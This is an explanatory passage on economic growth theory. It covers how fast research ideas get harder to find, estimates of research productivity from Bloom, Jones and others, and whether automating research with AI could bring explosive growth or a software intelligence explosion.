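Research spending also has to grow in line with output. Firms pay for research because a better product earns them extra profit until a rival improves on it. If discoveries come faster, each one earns that profit for a shorter time, and firms have less reason to spend. Trammell and Korinek note that growth doesn't accelerate in many lab equipment models for this reason, even though research in them uses only goods as inputs. Governments could make up for the missing spending, but the formula doesn't guarantee that they would.

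#### Research on a single technology

A larger economy might also spread its research over more products. In one family of theories, each new firm needs its own product to make a profit, so a country with twice as many researchers works on twice as many products, and each product improves no faster than before. On this view, growth stays steady whether or not ideas are getting harder to find, and a positive B in the table would not make growth accelerate.

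In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Trammell takes this view seriously because many growth theorists hold it, but he doubts that it explains most of the fall in research productivity. He found that almost all these models have the absurd implication that a country could produce unlimited output almost at once by quickly cutting its range of products and concentrating its researchers on the few that remained. The exception is a 1998 model by the economist Alwyn Young, in which adding researchers to the same product soon achieves almost nothing. In effect, λ falls towards 0 as research effort grows, instead of staying at 1 as in the table.

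### Growth that only looks like acceleration

The table also assumes that an economy devotes a constant share of its people and output to research, that its workers' education does not improve, and that it has no foreign technology to copy. All three conditions have changed a great deal in the past century, and each change can make growth speed up for a while even when B is 0 or negative.

#### A rising share of researchers

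Trammell notes that over the past century the share of people doing research, and the share of output spent on it, have grown even faster than population. For example, in the bottom row of the table, a β of 1.5 makes B −1. If an economy with these values is growing by 2% a year and suddenly triples the share of its workforce in research, growth jumps to 6%, ignoring the workers lost to production. Growth then falls as ideas get harder to find, and is back to 2% after 33 years, when output has tripled.

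If the share rises gradually, the extra growth is spread over decades, and an economist with data from only those decades could easily estimate a positive B. Le Van and colleagues find the same pattern in their model, where changing the share spent on research changes how rich the economy becomes but not how fast it grows in the long run. The share of people doing research also can't pass 100%, and the country would run short of people for other work long before that.

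#### Education

Schooling resembles a reinvested factor, because richer countries pay for more of it and better-educated workers produce more. Roodman treats skills this way in his example, with no upper limit. This would be like lowering f in the formula, since part of labour's contribution would then grow with output. But people can't keep adding years of school forever, and once they stop, this source of growth ends unless schools keep getting better.

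In Boppart and Klenow's figures, education's contribution to American growth rose from each period to the next, from 0.27 percentage points a year in 1948–73 to 0.59 in 2007–20. Technology's contribution fell from 3.19 to 0.72, rose to 2.08, then fell to 0.63. Growth in output per hour fell from 3.28% a year in the first period to 1.64% in the last. The slowdown would have been slightly worse without the extra schooling, so a temporary source of growth can mask a slowdown as well as be mistaken for an acceleration.

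#### Catch-up by poorer countries

Poor countries can grow quickly by adopting techniques that already exist. Boppart and Klenow show that output per worker in East Asia rose from a sixteenth of the American level in 1960 to almost a quarter in 2019, which means it grew an average of about 2.3 percentage points a year faster than in the United States. South Asia was also at about a sixteenth in the mid-1970s, fell further behind for a decade, and had passed an eighth by 2019.

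Catch-up can raise the world's growth rate even if no country's growth speeds up. If a rich country produces 90% of world output and grows by 2% a year, and a poorer one produces the other 10% and grows by 6%, world output grows by 2.4% at first. After 55 years the two economies are the same size and world output is growing by 4%, though the rich country is discovering things no faster than before. When the poorer country runs out of techniques to copy, its growth drops to 2%, and so does the world's.

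## How fast research has been getting harder

In a modern economy with a constant population, growth slows unless β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, is small. Estimates of β for the United States are about 3 or higher. The country has had to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

### Steady growth from a growing research workforce

In 1990 the economist Paul Romer published a model in which β is 0. A constant number of researchers then keeps technology growing at a constant rate, and twice as many researchers make it grow twice as fast. Romer saw no evidence that research opportunities were running out. Charles Jones objected in 1995 that American research effort had risen enormously while growth had not sped up. His alternative allows β to be above 0:

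dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

R is now research effort instead of land, and δ is a constant that sets the pace. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ · R^λ / A^β

If research effort grows at a rate n, the top of the fraction grows at λn. The bottom grows at β times the growth rate of A. Technology can grow steadily only if the two match, so

steady growth rate of A = λn/β

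Suppose λ is 1, β is 3 and research effort grows by 3% a year. Technology then grows by 1% a year. After 23 years there are twice as many researchers and technology is 26% better, which makes each researcher half as productive (1.26 cubed is 2). The two effects cancel, so technology keeps growing by 1% a year. If capital grows as fast as output and labour's weight in production is two thirds, output per person grows by 1.5% a year.

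The share of people who do research must eventually level off, and after that n can't exceed the population's growth rate. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth because research inside the model produces the growth, but the long-run rate depends on population growth, which comes from outside the model.

Moving more people into research therefore speeds growth up only for a while. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, calculates that if the steady rate is 1% and extra researchers raise it to 2%, growth falls halfway back to 1% after 14 years when β is 3 and after 203 years when β is 0.2. With the lower β, a temporary boost could easily be mistaken for a permanent one.

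#### A constant or shrinking number of researchers

With a constant number of researchers, technology keeps improving, but more and more slowly. If β is 3 and technology starts out growing by 1% a year, growth falls to 0.5% after 33 years and to 0.25% after 100. By then technology is 1.59 times as good as at the start, compared with 2.7 times if growth had stayed at 1%. Technology can improve without limit, but the first doubling takes 233 years and the second takes almost 1,900 more.

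*The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2022) shows that a shrinking population can end growth altogether. If the population falls by 1% a year forever, all its future research adds up to only a hundred years of research at today's level. In the example above, technology therefore never gets more than 59% better. With λ at 3/4 and β at 2, which fit the modern data about as well, the limit is an improvement of roughly 90%. Even if ideas never got harder to find, technology would stop at 2.7 times its starting level. Jones calls this outcome, in which living standards level off while the population dwindles, the Empty Planet.

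A shrinking population would not sustain growth just by having more machines per person. Machines wear out by 3% to 5% a year or more, while populations rarely shrink by more than 1% a year, so people would have to keep replacing machines much as they do now. A country could also put a growing share of its shrinking population into research, which would delay the end of growth but not prevent it.

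Growth need not slow down smoothly. In a model by Le Van and colleagues, old knowledge goes out of date, and the economy can swing between high and low innovation if the difficulty of finding ideas rises steeply enough as knowledge grows. When knowledge runs ahead of its steady path, new discoveries no longer make up for what becomes obsolete. Once knowledge has fallen back, discovery is easy again. They chose the model's values to push the theory to its limits, not to match a real economy.

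### Measuring research productivity

The best-known estimates of β come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They define research productivity as

research productivity = growth rate of technology / effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers is usually calculated as research spending divided by the average income of men with at least four years of college. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Without that step, research effort would seem to rise whenever salaries did.

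With λ at 1, research productivity falls by β percent for each 1% rise in technology, so β is the rate at which productivity falls divided by the rate at which technology grows. The number of transistors on a computer chip grew by about 35% a year between 1971 and 2014, doubling every two years. Research effort rose 18-fold over the same period while that growth rate held steady, so research productivity fell 18-fold, or 6.8% a year. β is therefore 6.8/35, or about 0.2.

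| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Research productivity, per year | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn, research on seeds | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | −9.9% | 7.2 |
| Corn, seeds and crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5-fold | −6.2% | 4.5 |
| Wheat, research on seeds | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | −6.1% | 6.8 |
| Cotton, seeds and crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | +1.3% | −0.9 |
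| New drugs | 1970–2015 | 9-fold | −3.5% | not calculated |
| Whole American economy | 1930–2015 | 23-fold | −5.3% | 3.4 |

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, yet chips have by far the lower β. This is because chip technology improved more than twenty times as fast, so the fall was spread over many more improvements, and each 1% improvement made the next one only slightly harder. Chip researchers used up the easy ideas quickly because firms kept hiring more researchers.

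The figures for individual fields depend on which research is counted. Including research on herbicides and pesticides cuts the rise in research effort for corn from 23-fold to 5-fold. For chips, the estimated fall in research productivity ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on how the spending of large electronics firms is divided up. The direction of the change is more reliable than its size, though cotton is an exception when crop protection research is included.

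Progress in medicine is harder to measure because a cure can't be expressed as a percentage improvement. For cancer, Bloom and colleagues compared the years of life saved by falling death rates with the number of published clinical trials. In 1985, more than eight years of life were saved per 100,000 people for each trial, but by 2006 the figure was just over one. Research productivity had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, however, so in some fields ideas may get easier to find before they get harder.

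"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures technological growth across the whole economy as the growth in output that extra labour and capital do not explain. Research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while this growth has roughly halved, so research productivity has fallen 41-fold. The main estimates set λ at 1. The paper also tries 3/4, which makes the effective rise in research effort smaller and lowers β.

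### Where recent American growth came from

If steady growth depends on population growth and β is around 3, American income per person should have grown much more slowly than its average of about 2% a year since the 1950s. Jones explains the difference with a rough breakdown of that growth.

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| More education | 0.5 | The years people can spend in school |
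| More of the population in paid work | 0.2 | Nobody is left to join the workforce |
| Better use of people's talents | 0.3 | Everyone already has the job that suits them best |
| A larger share of workers in research | 0.7 | Other work still needs doing |
| More people | 0.3 | Population growth |

Only the last source can continue indefinitely. The average American worker had about 4 years of schooling in 1900 and 13 by the end of the century, and each extra year raised output per worker by roughly 6%. Graduation rates have been flat since the 1990s. The share of the population with jobs rose from about 55% to 62%, mainly because more women entered the workforce. White men made up 94% of doctors, lawyers and managers in 1960 but 60% in 2010, so employers were drawing on more of the available talent.

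The split between the last two rows rests as much on an assumption as on measurement. Ideas contributed a total of about one percentage point a year. Jones set λ/β at one third, a value he had estimated in earlier work, so a workforce growing by 1% a year accounts for a third of a point. He attributed the rest to a rising share of researchers. Official statistics probably miss some research, such as the work of starting a new kind of business, so the true split is uncertain.

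Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, reports that American investment in research, software and entertainment has risen from about 1% of output in the 1930s to more than 6%. By his figures, if every share stopped rising and the workforce kept growing by 1% a year, growth in income per person would fall to about 0.3% a year. Slower population growth would reduce it further.

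Research could not rely for long on better researchers instead of more researchers. Twenty years of education might double what a researcher discovers, but only once. For ability to grow exponentially, children whose parents know twice as much would have to learn twice as much in each hour of school, and Jones finds essentially no evidence that they do.

The world could still find many more researchers. China and India each have about as many people as the United States, Western Europe and Japan combined, and until recently most Chinese and Indian people were too poor to work at the frontier of research. Women made up only 12% of American inventors in 2020, up from 4% in 1976. Drawing on this talent could keep research effort growing for decades, but it would also be a one-time gain.

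### What these estimates imply for the growth exponent

In the formula for B, technology multiplies all output. The 3.4 from Bloom and colleagues is already on that scale. In Jones's breakdown, technology multiplies labour, so β has to be divided by labour's weight of two thirds. His λ/β of one third gives a β of 3, which converts to 4.5. Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, found that research effort grew by 4.2% a year and ideas by 1.61%. The ratio gives a β of 2.6, which converts to 3.9.

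These estimates all measure research effort in people, so they already include the benefit of the better equipment that a richer economy buys for each researcher. The formula should therefore use them with θ, the reinvested share of research, set to 0. Counting the equipment separately, with θ at one third, would raise the first estimate from 3.4 to 3.9 and leave the modern B unchanged.

| Estimate, with λ = 1 | β in the formula | B, modern economy | B, Malthusian, land's share 1/3 | B, Malthusian, land's share 1/5 |
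|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues | 3.4 | −2.3 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Fernald and Jones | 3.9 | −2.6 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Jones | 4.5 | −3.0 | −0.5 | 0.1 |

With a modern B of −2.3, growth slows sharply if the number of researchers stays constant. An economy that started out growing by 2% a year would take 84 years to double its output, instead of the 35 years it would take at a steady 2%, and by then it would be growing by only 0.4% a year.

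#### Does the same β apply to the ancient world?

The fourth column of the table illustrates Ben Garfinkel's objection, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, that Kremer's model may not produce hyperbolic growth given recent data. With land's share at one third, B is exactly 0 when β is 3, and it is negative under all three estimates. Population growth would then have stayed constant or slowed, even when most people lived at subsistence and every gain in output fed more potential inventors.

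Kremer's own values, a λ of 1.2 and a β of 0.6, are based on the assumption that research effort grows only as fast as population, at 1% a year, while technology grows by 2%. Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by spending on formal research, which grew by more than 4% a year while technology grew by about 1.5%. The faster research effort grows for the same progress, the faster ideas must be getting harder to find.

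Spending on formal research may be the wrong measure of research effort in a world without laboratories. Garfinkel lists small improvements that farmers discovered through practice among the likely causes of premodern growth. In the comments on Garfinkel's review, Paul Christiano says most industries, even today, improve when people learn by doing and talk to each other. If every worker is a potential inventor, research effort grows only as fast as the workforce. Jones's figures of about 1% annual growth for both the workforce and ideas then give a β of 1 on the labour scale and 1.5 after conversion. The resulting Malthusian B is 0.5, close to Roodman's estimate from world output.

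That calculation errs in the other direction, because it counts discoveries made in modern laboratories as the work of ordinary workers. But it shows that changing who counts as a researcher can move B from below 0 to about a half. B also depends on land's share. With a β of 3.4, B is positive whenever land's share is below 29%. Kremer's own figure was one third, which he thought was high.

There is also little reason to expect β to have stayed the same throughout history. If ideas had always been getting harder to find, hunter-gatherers with today's population would innovate faster than the modern world does, because they would have as many inventors and far easier discoveries to make. Garfinkel, who gives this example, admits that it stretches the theory unfairly. Still, writing and printing presumably made later discoveries easier, which would have kept β low for a time. Modern estimates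 of β are much better evidence about modern growth than about ancient acceleration, so they weaken Kremer's explanation of ancient acceleration without refuting it.

### Growth that does not depend on size

The theories in which a growing economy spreads its research over more products date from the late 1990s. They have N products, and the quality of each one improves at a rate proportional to the number of people working on it:

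growth rate of quality = α · S/N

where S is the total number of researchers and α is a constant. If S and N both double when the population does, quality improves no faster than before. The 23-fold rise in American research effort would then be compatible with steady growth and a β of 0.

The economist Pietro Peretto cites a large literature which finds that product variety does rise with population, both over time and across countries.

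This theory predicts that research productivity stays constant within each product, so Bloom and colleagues studied chips and corn separately and found that it fell in both. Because each firm might have its own products, they also examined publicly traded American companies. Research productivity at these firms fell by about 9% a year on average, and it was roughly constant at fewer than one in twenty.

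Growth might instead come mainly from new products, as when electricity followed steam. *The Life Cycle of Ideas* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in economics research. It sorted 300,000 articles from 1950 to 2020 into 90 topics, most of which rose and then faded while total output kept growing. But if new products drove growth and were no harder to invent than before, economy-wide growth should have risen along with total research effort, and it did not. This argument would fail if all the additional researchers worked on improving existing products and none on inventing new ones. Bloom and colleagues can't exclude this, but they know of no model in which a growing economy would behave that way.

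### Are ideas scarcer, or worth less?

An OECD essay on the debate reports considerable agreement that a constant research effort has not kept technology improving at a constant percentage rate. The disagreement is over the cause. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises productivity by a constant percentage, and concede that a title about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve might have been more accurate. On that definition, anything that stops inventions from raising output looks like a shortage of ideas.

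*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) separates the two steps by counting patents. It matches American patents to census records of all private firms with employees, from 1977 to 2021. Real research spending roughly tripled over this period while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat, much as in the earlier work, but patents per dollar of research rose.

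Patents per dollar fell among firms listed on the stock market, which helps explain why earlier studies reached the opposite conclusion. These firms' share of all patents fell from 63% to 55% over the period. Even among listed firms, though, breakthrough patents per dollar rose. Breakthrough patents are those that least resemble earlier patents and most resemble later ones. Manufacturers' share of them fell from 73% to 12%, so studies of manufacturing now miss most of them.

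Extra spending also became more productive. In the late 1970s, a firm that doubled its research spending could expect about 20% more patents, and by the 2010s about 40% more. Firms whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link did not weaken. The part of that growth that patents do not predict declined, especially after 2002.

Patents are an imperfect measure of new ideas because patent offices and company lawyers can change how many patents the same research yields. The steady link between patents and growth makes it less likely that patents became worthless. But many ideas are never patented, and Fort and colleagues acknowledge that those ideas may matter more for growth and may have become harder to find. They also suggest that firms may now gain less from other firms' discoveries.

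The growth exponent depends on why research productivity has declined. The formula for B assumes that productivity falls because technology advances, and that it will keep falling as technology advances further. If regulation or weaker competition is responsible, as Fort and colleagues consider possible, β is lower than 3.4, and better policy could reverse some of the decline. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* similarly suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. The economists Ekerdt and Wu propose another explanation, that research productivity falls temporarily as research draws in people less suited to it. Bloom and colleagues try to allow for this by weighting researchers by pay, which works only if pay reflects talent for research.

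### Do larger populations still innovate more?

Comparing countries can't settle this, because ideas cross borders and differences in institutions can outweigh any effect of population size. According to Garfinkel, North and South Korea began with much in common, yet the South's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as the North's for much of its history.

Semi-endogenous theory predicts that a larger research workforce makes people richer, but that growth speeds up only when the workforce starts growing faster. Jones reports that the number of American researchers grew 3.2% a year between 1981 and 2002, but only 2.1% a year between 2002 and 2014. In Japan, growth in the number of researchers slowed from 3.3% to 0.5%. American productivity growth fell from 1.1% a year before 2003 to 0.6% afterwards. In manufacturing, where output is easier to measure, productivity growth fell from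 1.6% to 0.4%.

The theory predicts this kind of slowdown, but a single episode is weak evidence, and productivity growth fell more than the fall in research growth alone would explain. Slower population growth may also affect productivity through firms. In a model by Michael Peters and Conor Walsh, it leads to fewer new companies, less competition from newcomers and lower productivity growth, all of which have appeared in American data.

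## Whether AI researchers could restart the feedback loop

The feedback loop broke when extra output stopped producing extra people. AI could restore it if machines can do the work of researchers and other workers. A richer economy could then build more machines, so labour would again grow with output, whether or not people had more children.

Davidson made this case in 2021 while assessing whether world output might grow by more than 30% a year at some point this century. He called growth that fast explosive, because output would double in under three years. He found explosive growth plausible but far from certain, and stagnation plausible too.

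### The argument and its premises

Davidson starts from the old loop of ideas, output and people, and adds two premises: AI systems will substitute very effectively for people in research and production, and extra output will fund more AI systems. If both are right, new ideas raise output, the extra output funds more AI systems, and those systems produce more ideas.

In Roodman's data, world output growth first passed 0.03% a year in 5000 BC, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Davidson notes that if this trend is naively extrapolated, growth reaches 30% in only a few decades. The 5000 BC date depends on population estimates that are close to guesswork, but the acceleration since 1500 is much better documented. It shows that growth can accelerate for centuries, and Kremer's theory is one explanation.

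Davidson goes further and argues that, since the old loop accelerated growth, people should by default expect the new one to do the same. History can't establish that, because whether a loop accelerates depends on λ, β, θ and f. Ten thousand years of farming provide no evidence about how much research an AI system does for its cost, or how quickly millions of these systems would use up the easy discoveries.

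Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, find the argument persuasive even if Kremer was wrong about the past, because it follows from standard assumptions about production and research. They estimate about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century.

Most specialists did not expect such growth when Davidson wrote. In the survey he considered the most recent and thorough, every expert thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. Their average estimate was 2.1%. Davidson gives the survey limited weight because the experts were shown growth rates only for the twentieth century and the questions did not mention AI. The experts also rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10.

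### Partial and full automation

AI that replaces people changes two of the four numbers in the formula B = λθ − fβ. The reinvested share of research, θ, rises towards 1 because companies can buy AI researchers just as they buy microscopes. The fixed-factor share, f, falls towards the share of land, energy and other natural resources.

The table uses a λ of 1 and a β of 3.9, the American estimate that counts research equipment separately. It assumes that machines take over the same share of human work in research as in the rest of the economy. Only the last row includes natural resources, with a share of 5%.

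| Human work that machines take over | θ | f | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.67 | −2.3 |
| Half | 0.67 | 0.33 | −0.6 |
| 70% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| All | 1 | 0.05 | 0.8 |

If machines took over half of the work, research effort would respond much more strongly to output than it does today, but it would still grow too slowly to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. With a constant population, each doubling of output would cut the growth rate by about a third, compared with almost four fifths if machines took over none of the work.

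With full automation, B is 1 − 0.05 × 3.9, or about 0.8, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about three quarters. An economy that started with 3% annual growth would pass 30% after 37 years and reach a singularity four years later. This calculation leaves out the time it takes to build capital, which would slow growth in the last few years, and any burst of growth from the automation itself, which would make the singularity arrive sooner.

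The turning point comes when machines do about 70% of the work. This figure is based on a formula in which plentiful machine work can make up for much of the shortage of human work. If the remaining human tasks are indispensable, the turning point comes later.

Erdil and Besiroglu state the same condition for full automation differently. They take λ/β to be 0.32, from a later version of the estimates by Bloom and colleagues, so growth accelerates as long as the inputs that can't expand have a combined weight below 32%. The weight of natural resources is far below that today, but it could rise if everything else became abundant, which is why Erdil and Besiroglu list land and energy among the main uncertainties.

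#### More workers without more ideas

Growth could also become very fast even if technology did not improve. Erdil and Besiroglu show this with a model economy in which investment buys both ordinary capital and AI workers. Doubling both doubles output, so the economy grows at a constant rate as long as it invests the same share of its output. That rate depends on the cost of an AI worker.

The estimate of that cost starts from a rough figure of 10^15 calculations a second for the human brain. At the hardware prices used, a machine that powerful costs about $15,000. If it could do an average American worker's job, an economy that saved a fifth of its output, as Western countries normally do, would grow by more than 30% a year. Delays of a few years in building the machines would lower the growth rate only slightly.

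This would be extraordinarily fast exponential growth, with a B of 0 and no singularity. The figure assumes that AI software uses its hardware as efficiently as the brain does, and that chips don't get more expensive as demand for them rises sharply. Automating many jobs at once could also push growth above 30%, but only for a few years.

### A faster loop inside software

An economy-wide loop needs factories, power stations and customers. AI research might also form a much smaller loop, in which AI systems improve the software they run on. The mathematician Irving J Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" in 1966. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes how the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones later expressed his idea mathematically. In their model, a machine's capability grows at a rate that depends on its current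 capability, and a single number, which corresponds to B, determines whether growth speeds up or slows down.

An AI company has a certain stock of chips. If better software lets an AI researcher do the same work with half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers:

effective research labour = computing power × efficiency

Now let A stand for efficiency, keep the stock of chips constant, and suppose AI does all of the research. Research effort then rises in proportion to A, and the research equation becomes

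growth rate of A = constant × A^λ / A^β = constant × A^(λ − β)

So B = λ − β, and a singularity requires λ > β. Most researchers state this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

This loop is quick because a company can use better software without waiting for new machines. It is also fragile because β counts in full here, whereas in the whole economy it counts only in proportion to f. With a β of 3.4, as in the American economy, B would be −2.4, so the software loop can accelerate only if ideas run out far more slowly in software than in the economy as a whole.

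Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the two outcomes with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Its first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and then 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the next doubling takes three papers and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the one before, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and then just over 1 month. Infinitely many doublings then fit into eight months, at which point efficiency becomes infinite.

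#### The first jump

Full automation would also immediately enlarge the research workforce, whatever the value of r. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many researchers' work OpenAI's chips could do. The company can generate around 10^13 tokens (the fragments of text that AI models read and write) a day. In one set of research tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a person up to a day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies employ. The estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of about ten.

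This assumes that expert AI researchers would cost no more to run than today's models. If that holds, progress could be fast for a while even when r is below 1. Forethought considers a case in which the first doubling after automation takes a month and r is 0.7. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but efficiency still rises about 30-fold in the first ten months, which might well be mistaken for the start of an explosion.

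### Estimates of r

Nobody has yet observed AI systems doing all the research, so every estimate of r comes from a period when people did it. Researchers measure how fast efficiency has improved in some field, usually as the fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance, and compare that rate with the growth in research effort. Bloom and colleagues applied a similar method to chips and corn.

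Forethought drew on several such comparisons by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. They gave an r of 1.4 for image recognition, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. For algorithms of all kinds, Eth and Davidson compared a median improvement of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees, which gives an r of 4. After allowing for improvements that these measures miss, they settled on a range of 1 to 4 for AI software, then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because past progress came while computing power was growing fast.

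Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, measured research effort in three fields by counting published papers. Their central estimates were all above 1. Davidson and Thomas Houlden used image recognition and got a similar figure. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compared several of these results with a new estimate that mainly uses the cost of running AI models, whereas the others use the cost of training them.

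| Estimate | What it measures | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and others (2024) | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

The compute needed to run a model is the better measure because it determines how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can support. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at the leading laboratories has been growing about 2.4-fold. These rates are so close that a small error in either would move r across the threshold, and estimates of efficiency growth differ by as much as a factor of ten.

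#### From the ratio to a speed

Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's results across the three fields and obtained a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so B is 0.39. Each doubling of efficiency then raises the growth rate by 31%, and each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, about the recent pace for training efficiency, progress is ten times as fast as today after 17 months.

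That speed depends on the difference between λ and β, not just their ratio. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers speeds up discovery by a factor of 2.6. Kuruc's point about duplicated effort suggests a lower value. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, B falls to 0.28. Efficiency would then become infinite after about 25 months, compared with 19 months when B is 0.39.

The averages are also very uncertain. Ho and Whitfill's 90% intervals include values well below 1 in two of the three fields. For reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn by trial and error, the interval runs from 0.38 to 2.71. Their counts of language-model papers also omit ideas borrowed from other fields, such as a design from image recognition. If those fields grew more slowly than language-model research, total research effort did too, and the true r is higher.

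The second method instead puts r just below 1. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computing power about 3.7-fold. With computing power given two thirds of the weight, research inputs grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than training efficiency, which tripled each year.

### Experiments need computing power

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips. In the software loop, the researchers multiply while the number of chips stays the same, so they could end up waiting for chips to run their experiments.

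Ho and Whitfill consider a case where computing power has two thirds of the weight in research and can't grow, so only the remaining third responds to better software. In the notation used for the whole economy, θ is one third and B is λ/3 − β. This divides every estimate of r by three, which brings all of Ho and Whitfill's below 1. With the averages that Chan and colleagues use, B falls from 0.39 to −0.54.

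The effect would be stronger still if researchers and experiments are poor substitutes. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through one such case, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by at most about 30-fold. That rules out a singularity, but a year's worth of progress would still take only 12 days.

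It is an open question whether researchers and experiments are poor substitutes for each other. Whitfill and Wu (2025) point out in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that more thought can replace some experiments, because researchers can design them better and choose better what to test. Sceptics answer that someone must eventually try the idea at full scale. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that an intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

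Researchers can predict some results of large experiments from small ones. Forethought notes that OpenAI forecast certain properties of its GPT-4 model from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Researchers could also concentrate on improvements that need little training, such as better tools and instructions for existing models. More efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, although this helps less if the models that researchers want to understand grow at the same rate.

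Historical estimates of r are probably too high for a feedback loop running on a fixed stock of chips. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high computing power and much smaller ones at low computing power. Some of the past progress credited to software may therefore have happened only because companies kept buying chips. Ho and Whitfill propose testing this by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover.

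### Better AI and cheaper AI

The software formula treats a better researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. Ho and Whitfill object that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably achieve little. Tadepalli similarly notes that the formula implies enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

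A single task that AI can't do may hold up all the others. Suppose AI does 90% of the work in every research project instantly and for free, and people do the other 10% no faster than before. If they spend all their time on that 10%, they finish ten times as many projects, but adding more AI systems won't raise the number further. Aghion, Jones and Jones showed that the same problem, which economists call the Baumol effect, can keep growth modest in an economy that has automated nearly everything.

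Tadepalli builds a model of AI research from such tasks, similar to one that Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti use for the economy. In the model, AI can become more capable, which lets it do more kinds of task, or more efficient, which lets the same chips do more of the tasks it can already do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still require humans limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more tasks without adding to the workforce. Lasting acceleration requires both to improve fast enough, and the slower of the two determines the pace.

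The limit set by human tasks rises as AI takes over more of them. It also depends on how well extra work of one kind can make up for a shortage of another. With Tadepalli's central value for this, the limit is about 370 times the original pace, instead of ten times, when AI does 90% of the work. When AI does 99%, the limit is more than 100,000 times the original pace.

To estimate how quickly AI is automating human work, Tadepalli uses measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR records how long tasks take a skilled person and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Since 2023, that length has doubled every 131 days. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that AI can't yet do. About half of the increase in task length came from growing computing power. With software progress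 alone, about 31% of the work that only humans can do today would still require humans after a year.

On these figures, capability is improving more than three times as fast as the model requires, and efficiency only just fast enough. Tadepalli then drew 200,000 sets of values from the plausible ranges. Progress accelerated without limit in 49% of them, and efficiency was the weaker of the two factors in 80%. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so the 49% doesn't reflect that objection.

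The capability estimate relies on software and research tasks whose completion times METR could measure. AI may take longer to automate tasks that last months or whose success is hard to judge. Automation would then slow even if the measured task length kept doubling.

#### The same problem in the whole economy

The wider feedback loop can continue even if some tasks are not automated. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which AI learns each task from data that the economy generates. People keep doing some tasks for a long time because computing power is too expensive to use on them, even though AI could do them. When the economy can also reinvest output in more capital, growth still becomes infinite in finite time. In this model, data never lose their value, and each new batch both improves automated work and extends automation to more tasks.

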